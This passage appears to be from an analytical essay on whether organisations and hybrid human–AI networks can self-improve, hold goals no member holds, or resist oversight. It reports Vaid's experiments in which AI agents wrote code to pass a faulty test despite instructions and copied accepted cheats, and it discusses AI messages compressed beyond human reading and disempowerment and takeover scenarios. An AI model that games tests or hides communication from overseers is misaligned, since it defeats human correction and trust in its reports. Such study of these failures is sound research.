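An organised network might still become dangerous gradually, by improving its own ability to improve. In a LessWrong forum post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, Sebastian Benthall argued that this is already happening. The post dates from around the end of 2012, well before today's language models, so it deals with the narrow-tool case almost by default.

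Benthall counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, so its thinking power includes warehouses full of machines and isn't limited by the size of human brains. Many organisations are far better than any individual at achieving their goals. They also try to improve their own intelligence by hiring analysts, buying computers and paying for AI research. Benthall concludes that if people should fear a self-improving intelligence with inhuman motives, they should already be worried about "mean" organisations.

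Luke Muehlhauser, who then led an institute concerned with superintelligent machines, had objected that organisations are not versatile enough to count as superintelligences, because no company is better than people at everything from composing music to proving theorems. Benthall replies that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should matter. That reply is good enough for deciding whether an organisation is dangerous, but not for deciding whether it is a superintelligence in the full sense.

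Readers who commented on the post raised harder objections. One was that a company gains less from each extra employee as it grows. Benthall answered that a machine might also face diminishing returns, and that some companies are enormously powerful despite them. Another reader raised the bandwidth objection and concluded that organisations can do more than a person, but not better. Benthall pointed to a chain of shops that records what its customers buy and uses the patterns to set prices and stock its shelves, which no individual could do. The reader replied that this works by removing people from the process, and that it is only as good as the algorithms.

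The objection that matters most is about rates. A software company can use its own program for tracking bugs to improve that same program, so it does improve itself in a loop. But what happens next depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If the figure is 0.9, the total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10,

and the company ends up with ten times the first gain and no more. If the figure is 1.1, the gains never stop growing, and the fiftieth is already more than a hundred times the first. The commenter who made this argument thought that companies were far below 1, mainly because they can't rewrite or copy their staff. A second programmer takes as long to learn a piece of software as the first one did. Someone else replied that companies replace people with machines one task at a time, and that whole economies grow exponentially. Nobody in the discussion had measured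 the figure.

The computer industry is probably the best test of whether a mixed network could improve itself explosively. Engineers design each generation of chips with software that runs on the previous one, so people and narrow tools have been improving the tools they work with for decades. Genewein and colleagues report that computing power per dollar has grown by about 1.5 times a year for sixty years, which compounds to a factor of tens of billions. They also cite an estimate that keeping up this pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Benthall was right that such networks improve themselves, and the gains have been enormous. But the growth has been steady and has needed more and more people, so it does not look like an explosion.

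More specialisation could help a mixed network become more capable. Genewein and colleagues describe a loop in which dividing up work frees resources that the group then spends on more specialists. They note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. Narrow tools free people in the same way, but those people still need years of training before they can do research. A company using artificial researchers could start up twenty times as many within weeks. Growth would then not depend on the supply of people, but the network would no longer consist of just people and narrow tools.

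## Whether a network can have goals that no member holds

The Manhattan Project had a goal because a government gave it one. Likewise, an insurer that overcharges old customers on its chief executive's orders is carrying out one member's plan. Neither case is evidence that a network can have goals of its own.

A group agent is a group whose behaviour people can predict well by treating it as one agent with its own beliefs and goals. Such a group would be evidence that a network can have goals that no member holds. So would a process that selects outcomes without being an agent, such as a market. For example, a town's worst bakery closes when customers buy their bread elsewhere and it runs out of money, even though nobody decided that it should close.

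The insurer's letters went through a similar process. Suppose a tenth of its renewal letters are obscure, and that these lead to half as many phone calls as the clear ones. Each year managers drop the templates that cause the most calls and copy the others, so an obscure template is twice as likely to survive as a clear one. The odds that a letter is obscure start at 1 to 9 and double every year. After four years they are 16 to 9, so 64 per cent of the letters are obscure, and after seven years 93 per cent are. This can happen without any manager wanting obscure letters or even noticing that they are obscure.

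Selection and agency respond differently to obstacles. If a regulator required price increases to be in large print on the first page, selection could get round the rule only after somebody happened to write a letter that distracted readers in some other way. An agent that wanted to hide the increase could plan such a letter before the rule came into force. Selection is usually slower and is limited to what somebody has already tried, but it can be just as persistent.

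### A board that overrules all its directors

The best-known argument that groups can be agents starts from a puzzle about voting. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, takes it from legal theory. Three judges must find a defendant liable if the defendant's negligence caused an injury and the defendant also had a duty of care towards the victim. They vote like this:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
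|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did negligence cause the injury? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the defendant owe the victim care? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the defendant liable? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two conditions for liability and a majority also denies liability. The defendant therefore wins if the court votes on the verdict, but loses if it votes on each condition and derives the verdict from the results. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma.

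This conflict need not be rare. Each judge can answer the first two questions in four ways, so three judges can answer them in 64. The conflict arises when one judge says yes to both, another says yes only to the first, and the third says yes only to the second, which happens in 6 of the 64 cases. If judges voted at random, it would arise about 9 per cent of the time with three judges and about 25 per cent of the time in a very large group. Real votes aren't random, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale.

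When a decision depends on three conditions, a group that votes on each one can commit itself to something every member rejects. In Pettit's example, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They ask whether the danger is serious, whether the protection would work and whether they could bear the loss. Each of three employees says no to a different question, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each question gets two yes votes, so a chair who took a vote on each would announce that the sacrifice had been approved.

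The insurer could arrive at its loyalty premium in the same way. Suppose it insures landlords as well as homeowners, and three directors vote on three proposals: to keep total income up, to charge new homeowners less and to hold landlords' prices steady. If all three pass and the number of customers stays the same, existing homeowners must pay more.

| Director | Keep income up | Charge new homeowners less | Hold landlords' prices | Charge existing homeowners more |
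|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The votes could be months apart. Pettit points out that any group that decides one issue after another will eventually face an issue that its earlier decisions have already settled. The insurer might never hold a fourth vote. Someone would enter the three resolutions into the pricing tool as limits, and the tool would calculate the increase.

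### From votes to group agents

Pettit and Christian List argue that groups which handle this problem well are agents. A group can't act on its decisions and defend them if it keeps contradicting itself. List and Pettit also proved that no rule, majority voting or otherwise, guarantees consistent answers to connected questions if it allows members any consistent set of opinions, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way, based only on the votes on that question.

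A group must therefore sometimes overrule its members, for example by letting earlier votes settle a later question. Pettit calls this "collectivizing reason". The group's position can then differ from that of most or even all of its members, so anyone dealing with the company has to ask what the board has resolved rather than what the directors think. List and Pettit conclude that such a group is an agent in its own right, with something like beliefs and goals and a way of acting on them. Their argument doesn't require the group to be conscious.

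A sceptic can answer that the directors' nine votes and the rule for combining them explain everything the board did. This is Rupert's appeal to Occam's razor again, a reasonable objection to the idea of group minds. But it doesn't solve the practical problem, because the company is still committed to a price increase that no director wanted.

Strategic voting is a more serious difficulty. Director A, seeing where the resolutions were heading, could vote against the discount for new homeowners despite favouring it. The discount would then fail two votes to one, and the price increase would fail with it. Moen (2024), in *Collective agency and positive political theory*, argues that people who treat groups as agents overlook how much such manoeuvres matter. Moen also notes that many political theorists take the same voting puzzles to show the opposite, that groups are not rational decision-makers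 at all. Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the conditions behind List and Pettit's argument neither describe how groups form judgements nor set a standard that groups ought to meet.

Strategic voting protects a group only if its members can see what their votes add up to. Three directors with all the decisions on one sheet of paper probably can, but three departments making the same decisions over several years may not. A pricing tool that receives the results also has no preference about how old customers are treated that would lead it to resist them. A hybrid network may therefore be more exposed to this problem than a committee is. Still, one unwanted commitment does not amount to a goal, since the directors might vote again after hearing the first complaints.

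### A test for group agency

Treating a group as an agent is useful if it helps to predict what the group will do. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical test that compares two models of the same group. The detailed model includes every member and what each one responds to. The simple model replaces several members with a single agent with one goal. The group counts as a collective agent if the two models make matching predictions, both when nobody interferes and when somebody changes the members' circumstances or incentives.

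The changes matter because almost any behaviour fits some goal. A stone behaves exactly like an agent that doesn't care what happens, since such an agent can do anything without failing. Jørgensen and colleagues call this trivial agency. A non-trivial agent must change how it acts in response to at least some changes around it.

Their main example is a kind of machine-learning system called an actor-critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its only aim is to be accurate. The actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part aims at the reward itself, but the system as a whole behaves as if it did.

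In a simple hybrid network, a program forecasts the income from two renewal letters, and a clerk sends whichever has the higher forecast. Suppose that 70 per cent of customers renew after a clear letter and 85 per cent after an obscure one, and that each renewal is worth £100. The program forecasts £70 and £85 per letter, so the clerk sends the obscure one. If a newspaper campaign then cuts renewals after obscure letters to 60 per cent, an accurate forecast falls to £60 and the clerk switches to the clear letter. Anyone who treated the program and the clerk as one agent that wanted income would have predicted both choices, although the clerk may not know what the numbers mean.

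The two descriptions agree in general, not just for these figures. Suppose an action leads to a good result with probability *s*, and the average reward is *g* after a good result and *h* after a bad one. An accurate critic predicts

*s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *h*,

which is the same quantity that an agent seeking reward would try to make as large as possible.

Inspecting a network part by part can therefore miss an incentive that the whole network has. Neither the program nor the clerk alone has an incentive to influence customers, but together they choose the letter that influences customers most profitably. Jørgensen and colleagues explain the same puzzle in actor-critic systems, where an established method for finding an agent's incentives misses the whole system's incentive to affect its surroundings.

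But somebody told the program to forecast income rather than complaints. The example therefore shows how a network can pursue a goal that none of its current members holds, but not how a goal could arise that nobody ever chose. An old target that everyone has forgotten would be enough for the premise, and it would be easier to fix than a goal nobody chose, because someone could find the setting and change it.

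### When a collective agent does not form

Two agents with the same goal may still not act as one. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents with the same payoff each choose between two options. Suppose they are departments choosing between an old records system and a new one. Each scores 1 if both use the old system, 2 if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ. Once both have the old system, neither gains by changing alone, so they may never switch. A single agent in charge of both would choose the new system straight away, so the simple model's prediction is wrong. The prediction would be right if each department assumed the other would adapt to its choice.

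Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that collective agency cannot arise in certain networks. The supposed agent is at most a trivial one if three conditions hold:

- The simple model matches the detailed one, and every change that someone could make to the simple model corresponds to a change in the detailed one.
- The simple model keeps apart all the different situations that the supposed agent's decision directly depends on.
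- Every member that the simple model merges into this agent follows a fixed rule, which stays the same whatever happens to the rest of the network.

A fixed rule can produce different actions in different cases. For example, a clerk who follows a printed table may send different letters to different customers. But if obscure letters stopped making money, the clerk would keep sending them, because nothing would change the table.

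This proof is reassuring about a network whose tools never change and whose staff follow a manual exactly, but few companies are like that. A tool's rule changes if the supplier retrains it on last month's results, and the staff's rule changes if a manager rewrites the manual. The proof then can't rule out that the network is an agent, though it may still not be one.

### Three ways for a country to vote

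The way a group makes decisions can matter a great deal. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, each of which voted on how much to pollute. If a country emits *q* and the world emits *Q* in total, a citizen's satisfaction is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *a*, *b* and *d* vary from person to person. Citizens therefore benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's.

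The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's new level of pollution by treating the country as one agent with preferences of the same form as a citizen's. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would not change.

| How each country decides | Error if treated as one agent | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
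|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest total satisfaction, with payments that make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Takes the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Lets a randomly chosen citizen decide | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The success in the first row is close to guaranteed, because adding up preferences of this form gives another preference of the same form. The median vote is a better test, and under it the countries still behaved much like single agents. When a random citizen decided, the result depended on who that citizen was, and treating the country as one agent was worse than assuming no change.

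None of these rules gives a citizen a reason to vote dishonestly, so the simulation doesn't answer the objection about strategic voting. It does help separate agency from misalignment. A country that follows the median vote is predictable as an agent because it does roughly what a citizen with middling views wants. The worry about hybrid networks is that a group will act as one agent and also move away from what its members want. In this simulation, the rules that made the group act as one agent did not make it move away from what its members wanted.

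### Companies as misaligned agents

Some people think companies are already misaligned superintelligences. Companies make plans and act on them. They outperform individuals at many kinds of work, and they pursue profit, while most people care more about other things. Benthall's warning about "mean" organisations belongs to this line of thought.

Most companies fall well short of superintelligence in the full sense, but the claim that their goals can be misaligned is stronger. Tobacco companies have profited for decades from a product that kills many of its users. A group that consistently does this fits the definition of a misaligned network, at least if the people affected include the families of dead smokers.

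Critics of the comparison reply that companies pursue profit much less single-mindedly than it suggests. Staff pull in different directions, and some managers prefer a quiet life to a bigger market share. Executives also turn down profitable schemes because they fear being personally prosecuted. If employees murdered a rival's chief executive, their company might benefit, but they would go to prison and receive little of the money.

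Companies also consist of people who want to stay alive. A tobacco company's directors might approve dishonest advertising, but they would balk at a plan that killed everyone, themselves included, and so would the staff who had to carry it out. A company very rarely acts against the personal interests of all its directors, employees and shareholders.

This reply is convincing about extreme goals but less so about ordinary ones. Nobody at the insurer had to suffer for it to overcharge old customers, and many of the staff may have received a bonus. The people who could have objected most strongly were outside the company.

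Replacing staff with tools weakens these protections to different degrees. A call handler who feels sorry for an elderly caller may find a discount that the company would rather not give, and may mention the case to a manager. A program gives the discount only if its settings allow it. If the insurer replaces two hundred call handlers, it loses people who might have softened its policy or complained about it.

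Fear of prosecution remains, because a court can still punish the directors, but it now affects fewer people, who may know less about what the company is doing to its customers. People's refusal to take part in their own destruction should last longest. As long as people make the final decisions, they will reject a plan they recognise as fatal. But the directors in the voting example could bring about a price increase without recognising it, and a disastrous plan might also reach a board in pieces that look harmless. Gradual disempowerment, the worry that people may be unable to step in after handing most of their work to machines, is about oversight rather than goals.

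Tools could also provide some protection, because modern drafting tools are often language models, and some models refuse instructions or report problems. How reliably they do so depends partly on the behavior they observe in other systems.

### Cheating without a ringleader

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how cheating spreads among AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run some tests on its answer. One test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote a program that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

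Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which rarely cheated on its own. In teams, agents could open a shared record of what their teammates had submitted in the previous round.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| An empty record, and a sentence saying that work passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
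| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, rejected by an AI reviewer in nearly every case | 34% |

No ringleader started the cheating in these teams. In the first round, when there was nothing yet to copy, 133 of 408 agents cheated. The sentence about acceptance seems to have caused most of this, since 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when they saw it, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record without the sentence. An automatic check then marked the cheats as accepted, and in later rounds nearly every agent who saw one cheated too. Like the insurer's count of phone calls, the check rewarded something close to what people wanted but not the same.

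Agents may have cheated because they took the label as permission, or because the record showed them a method that passed, whereas honest programs always failed. Both probably contributed. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96 to 68 per cent, so the label mattered, but most agents still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. In every network, Vaid planted one agent to cheat and 64 to be honest. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated grew from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

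Copying does not explain all of the cheating. Of the 191 remaining agents, 21 (11 per cent) cheated, and at most six of them were neighbours of the planted cheater. Some agents apparently cheated because they saw honest neighbours fail. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent cheated after seeing six honest failures, while none cheated when the record was empty. The spread also depended on the task. The networks worked on two programming problems, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

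Warnings from an honest agent reduced cheating, particularly if they came early. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12 per cent with warnings and 30 per cent without. In small teams, 20 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if it was already labelled as accepted in the record.

These experiments are good evidence that bad conduct can spread through a group with no planner. They are weaker evidence about hybrid networks, because the subjects were general agents that could read files, write code and run tests, and no people worked with them. The insurer's pricing tool gets no information about how the hiring tool works, so bad conduct couldn't spread between them in this way. It could spread among the insurer's staff, since they read each other's work and see what gets approved.

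Agents also passed on much less of the habit of cheating through a short note than through a full conversation. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. If the tools in a network exchange only brief notes, that might limit the spread of bad conduct as well as good ideas.

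The choice of model can matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid tested no other model from the same maker and used only problems of this type, but the result suggests that a company could make its network more honest by replacing a tool, without changing the organisation.

### The global brain

The broadest claim about networks with goals of their own concerns the internet and everyone on it. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that many people are becoming parts of one or more global brains. Her argument has four premises:

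1. AI keeps improving until there are "hyperintelligent" systems, which are either superintelligent or much better than people at some things and worse at others.
2. At least one of these systems is a global brain. It is spread across the internet, works with leading apps and search engines, and adapts as its parts interact.
3. People exchange information with it in both directions, through brain implants, wearable devices or just their phones.
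4. If all this is true, those people are part of a global brain.

The first premise is easy to accept, because a chatbot that writes ten pages in seconds but invents some of its sources is already hyperintelligent by this definition. The third is also fairly easy to accept. Schneider's best example is social media, where an algorithm chooses what people see and adjusts to how they react.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, and Schneider admits that it is difficult to tell whether it is true. She points to companies such as Google, which connect their search, email, maps and documents more closely every year. If the premise isn't true already, she expects it to become true within five to ten years of January 2025, when she finished the paper. Services are becoming more closely connected, but that doesn't show that they will act as one system.

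Even if all four premises are true, the argument does not establish that the network has goals of its own. Schneider's definition of a global brain includes both autonomous ones, which set their own goals that may conflict with those of their owners, and "leashed in" ones, which an organisation controls. A government that used a leashed-in global brain to watch its citizens would be extremely dangerous, but the network would be pursuing the government's goals.

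The case for an autonomous global brain rests mainly on the unexpected behavior of AI systems. Schneider notes that large systems have developed abilities their makers didn't predict, and that interacting systems may do even stranger things. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which teams of AI players learned to stockpile objects during hide-and-seek. But OpenAI had trained both teams to win, so they had found an unexpected way to pursue a goal they were given. A network can also behave unpredictably without having any goal, as the weather does.

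The test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose would be a better guide, because it requires a supposed goal to predict what happens when someone interferes. But it would be hard to apply here. Schneider points out that networks owned by different companies overlap and that some of their parts are secret, so even experts may not be able to tell where one network begins and ends. This is a reason for concern, as she says, but it also makes her second premise very hard to check.

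Social media is better described as selection than as a global brain. Platforms promote whatever keeps people watching, and according to Schneider this favours posts that provoke fear and anger, which drive users into hostile camps. The companies chose to maximise the time people spend on their platforms, but the hostility came from an algorithm and millions of users responding to each other. It could continue for years without anyone wanting it.

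Schneider's most useful point is that competing companies build and adjust their AI services separately, so each can correct its own product, but none has the authority to correct what the products do together. This point holds even without a global brain. The insurer has the same problem on a small scale with its four suppliers.

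## Whether such a network would resist oversight

Suppose a regulator orders the insurer to stop overcharging its loyal customers, and the company obeys by switching off the pricing tool. Renewals still have to go out, so the staff use the most recent price table they can find. The tool produced that table, so the overcharging continues even though nobody has defied the regulator.

Here, a network resists oversight when someone tries to correct it and its ordinary workings undo the correction, even if no one intends this. Harm that lasts only because nobody has tried to stop it doesn't count. A chief executive who hides the price table from inspectors is also resisting oversight, but that is one person's wrongdoing, which courts have long experience of handling.

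Resistance is a matter of degree. Suppose ordinary work adds £10 a year to the average overcharge, and a yearly inspection removes half of the total. The overcharge settles at £20 just before each inspection, because the inspector removes £10 and the next year's work adds it back. If the yearly growth is *g* and the inspector removes a share *c*, the peak settles at *g*/*c*. Removing nine-tenths would lower the peak to about £11, but eliminating the overcharge would require stopping the growth.

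### Fifty years of leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers died after making the additive at a New Jersey refinery, and the following year the manufacturer suspended sales while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. In 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban but asked for longer studies. Sales resumed, and the government did not carry out the studies. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

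Part of the difficulty was that so many people contributed to the lead pollution. Carmakers built the engines, refiners bought the lead additive and mixed it into the fuel, filling stations sold the fuel, and drivers burned it. Nobody could tell whose exhaust had put the lead into a particular child's blood. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls this kind of difficulty the "problem of many hands" and predicts that it will make accountability hard to trace in large groups of AI agents.

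Each refiner also stood to lose money if it was the only one to stop adding lead. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten refiners each earn $100 million a year from leaded petrol. If one gives up lead by itself, it earns $80 million, because its fuel makes engines knock and drivers switch to other brands. If all ten give it up, each earns $98 million. So even a refiner that would happily accept a ban on all ten will not stop first.

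The leaded petrol business carried on when key participants stepped away. Thomas Midgley, who discovered the lead additive, took time off with lead poisoning in 1923, and the petrol still went on sale that year. In 1962 General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey sold the company that made the additive, and the new owners kept making it.

Meanwhile the public came to depend on the product because carmakers designed more powerful engines around it. Ending its use would have been much easier in 1925 than in the 1960s, when a sudden ban would have left millions of people with cars that ran badly.

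The industry also influenced the people who might have checked it. Robert Kehoe, the manufacturer's medical director, ran an industry-funded laboratory and was for decades the leading American authority on lead and health. Tobacco companies had similar success. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites their decades-long campaign as a case of economic power shaping both government policy and public attitudes.

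Executives defended leaded petrol on purpose, so the resistance was partly intentional. But intention explains the lobbying better than it explains the rest of the resistance, since drivers who needed the fuel and refiners who couldn't afford to be the first to stop making it had no plan to resist.

The correction eventually worked. New pollution limits led American carmakers to fit catalytic converters in the 1970s, and lead ruins converters, so some of the network's most powerful members now needed unleaded fuel. Independent scientists had also shown how much lead people were carrying in their bodies. The case is good evidence both that a network of people can undo corrections for half a century and that it won't necessarily do so forever. The case involved no AI, and none of the five mechanisms requires it.

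### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies could become hard to correct in a more permanent way, as AI takes over work that people do now. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large systems such as the economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems need their labour and thinking.
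3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a rich industry buys favourable laws.
6. If many systems drift together, people could permanently lose the power to influence them, and perhaps the means to survive.

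The second half of step 2 is the most original part of the argument. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police, who can refuse an order. According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments paid for schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. They compare this with states that live mainly on oil income, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

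The oil states are suggestive evidence, but Norway has a great deal of oil and remains thoroughly democratic. A defender of the argument could answer that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and that the state has never stopped needing its people because they still work and pay taxes. That answer is fair, but it also means that no existing country properly tests the argument. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that the effect of needing people is hard to recognise because nobody has seen its absence.

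Step 3 is much stronger for general agents than for narrow tools. As the paper explains, earlier machines took over particular tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. The risk it describes comes from AI that can replace human thinking nearly everywhere, which leaves people no other work to move to. A society with only narrow tools would still need people for whatever the tools can't do.

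Narrow AI tools can weaken workers' ability to check a single network by striking, even if they leave that check intact in the economy as a whole. If an insurer's two hundred call handlers strike, it cannot answer its phones. If a tool takes nine-tenths of the calls and the remaining twenty handlers strike, the managers can probably cover for them. The other hundred and eighty may well have found jobs elsewhere, as weavers did, but they can no longer disrupt the insurer by striking.

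Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who noticed what was happening might still fail to stop it, because organisations that keep people in charge may lose out to those that don't, and remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone whose job has gone, people have less economic power over the state and the state has more over them. Living off shares in the automated companies might not protect people's power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of England's landowners, who were rich when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

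These replies show that the process could be hard to stop, but they don't establish that it has begun. The paper proposes ways to find out, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, but offers no such measurements. It says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome, though it lists partial measures, including faster democratic procedures and limits on what AI systems may own.

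### The walk to the restaurant

Competition plays a large part in this argument, and *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) had earlier described how it could keep a process going. Critch defines a robust agent-agnostic process as one that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. The simplest example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front may change places with those at the back. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one person, which was also true of the ten refiners.

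In Critch's main story, companies buy software that helps managers make decisions. Competitors have to copy them, and over the years software and robots replace managers, engineers and then nearly everyone else. The companies trade with each other faster than regulators can follow, and finally use up resources that people need to live. In a second version, engineers are replaced first, and in a third, the banks keep up with the companies. All three versions end the same way, because competition keeps rewarding whoever automates next. Critch calls this pressure a control loop. In the inspection example, the control loop would be whatever adds the £10 each year.

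Critch wrote all the versions, so their agreement is not evidence that the real economy would behave like this. A reader who admired the post objected that it assumes companies nearly always make the most efficient change available, when big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can push back. Another reader thought the post was a distraction, arguing that the largest dangers come from AI systems that are agents with goals.

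The cost of looking after people might also be too small for competition to punish. Suppose one company reinvests all its profits and another spends 5 per cent of them on treating people decently, so that it grows at 95 per cent of the first company's rate. By the time the first has grown a thousandfold, the second has grown

1,000⁰·⁹⁵ ≈ 708 times,

and is still about seven-tenths of its rival's size. This is a strong objection if markets reward size gradually. It is weaker if customers all go to whoever is slightly faster or cheaper, as they do in some kinds of trading, because then a 5 per cent handicap can lose a company all of its business.

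Critch doesn't think every process of this kind is bad. Organisations that run dangerous equipment with very few accidents have routines that protect people whoever is on duty. The three bearings on the Palau worked like this, since a wrong one enlarged the triangle no matter which sailor had taken it. A network can therefore keep catching errors even as its members change, just as it can keep making errors.

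### Refusing, leaking and switching off

One of Critch's shorter stories is closer to a hybrid network. Two hostile countries each have a system for detecting attacks, and each has publicly told its officers to retaliate with everything they have if the system detects one. A false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. In another version, machines give the order without the officers, with the same result.

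A real officer in a similar position behaved differently. Stanislav Petrov was on duty on 26 September 1983 when a Soviet early-warning system signalled that American missiles were on their way. He correctly judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. A person inside a network can ask whether an instruction makes sense, which is the best reason to expect hybrid networks to be easier to correct than networks made only of machines.

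People can also report wrongdoing, and if all four hundred of the insurer's staff know about a scandal, somebody probably will. But people report only what they recognise as wrong. If only five of them see enough to understand that the company is overcharging old customers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that anyone does is only about 5 per cent. Splitting responsibility among many people therefore leaves nobody to blame and few people who know there is anything to report.

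A court can order a company to stop, fine it and sometimes imprison its managers. Staff can strike. These checks are slow, but societies have long used them against powerful organisations, often with success.

Narrow tools are easier to correct in one respect, because they do nothing to prevent anyone from switching them off. The insurer's forecasting tool has no plans that a shutdown would interrupt. Switching it off becomes difficult when people have come to rely on it. A company that keeps an old price table made without the tool, and staff who can still set prices by hand, can switch the tool off on a Friday and open on Monday. A company without such staff may hardly be able to use the off switch.

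### Channels that people can read

Slow channels can make a network easier to oversee. *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020) compares a single very capable AI system with a group of AI systems that can do just as much work together. The parts of a single system may develop their own specialised ways of communicating, while the members of a group need some standard language, which gives an outsider a better chance of understanding them. Ngo adds that agents could exchange data at any speed their designers allow, and suggests that restricting their bandwidth might make them easier to understand.

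The low bandwidth that limits a hybrid network's reasoning also makes the network easier for people to inspect. At the insurer, almost everything that passes from one tool to another goes through an email, a spreadsheet or a meeting, and most of it leaves a record in ordinary words that people can read without decoding.

A commenter on Ngo's post points out that agents that have to save bandwidth will compress their messages, and that a perfectly compressed message looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress it. People do a mild version of this with jargon and abbreviations, but a new employee can usually learn those in a few weeks, so the problem is far more serious for groups of AI agents.

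Ngo also suggests that a group may pursue goals less single-mindedly than one system would, because its members want different things. But he thinks a group may be harder to retrain, because it's difficult to work out which member deserves the credit or blame for a joint result. A regulator who wants to change the insurer's behaviour faces the same problem.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Readable messages are little help to overseers if events move faster than anyone can read. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The market was already a mixed network, in which people and trading programs traded with each other.

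That afternoon an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the main index of American shares. The program was a very narrow tool, set to aim for sales equal to 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. As the price fell, other programs began passing the same contracts rapidly back and forth. This raised the number traded, so the selling program, following its settings exactly, sold faster.

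At 2.45 p.m. the exchange's own software paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The official investigation partly attributed the recovery to the pause. One event can't show that the price would have kept falling without the pause, and economists still disagree about how much of the crash that one sale caused.

The pause suited this problem unusually well. A single exchange handled all trading in the contract and had the authority to stop it. The software could recognise trouble from prices and orders alone, without human input. Stopping trading for five seconds did almost no harm and gave buyers who thought the price absurdly low time to return.

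The pause also worked only for the trading it covered. Many individual shares kept falling afterward, and some briefly traded at a cent. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares too.

Hardly any of these conditions held for leaded petrol. Nobody could have stopped every refiner at once without a new law, the harm took decades to measure, and stopping was expensive. The insurer is an intermediate case. One company controls its pricing tool and could stop it today, but a five-second pause in overcharging would achieve nothing, and no alarm would have alerted anyone to the problem. Interruption is a good remedy for networks that go wrong quickly and visibly, but somebody has to notice slow drift before they can interrupt it.

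### The agents that were meant to work alone

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 tested several of these checks on a network of general agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both research organisations.

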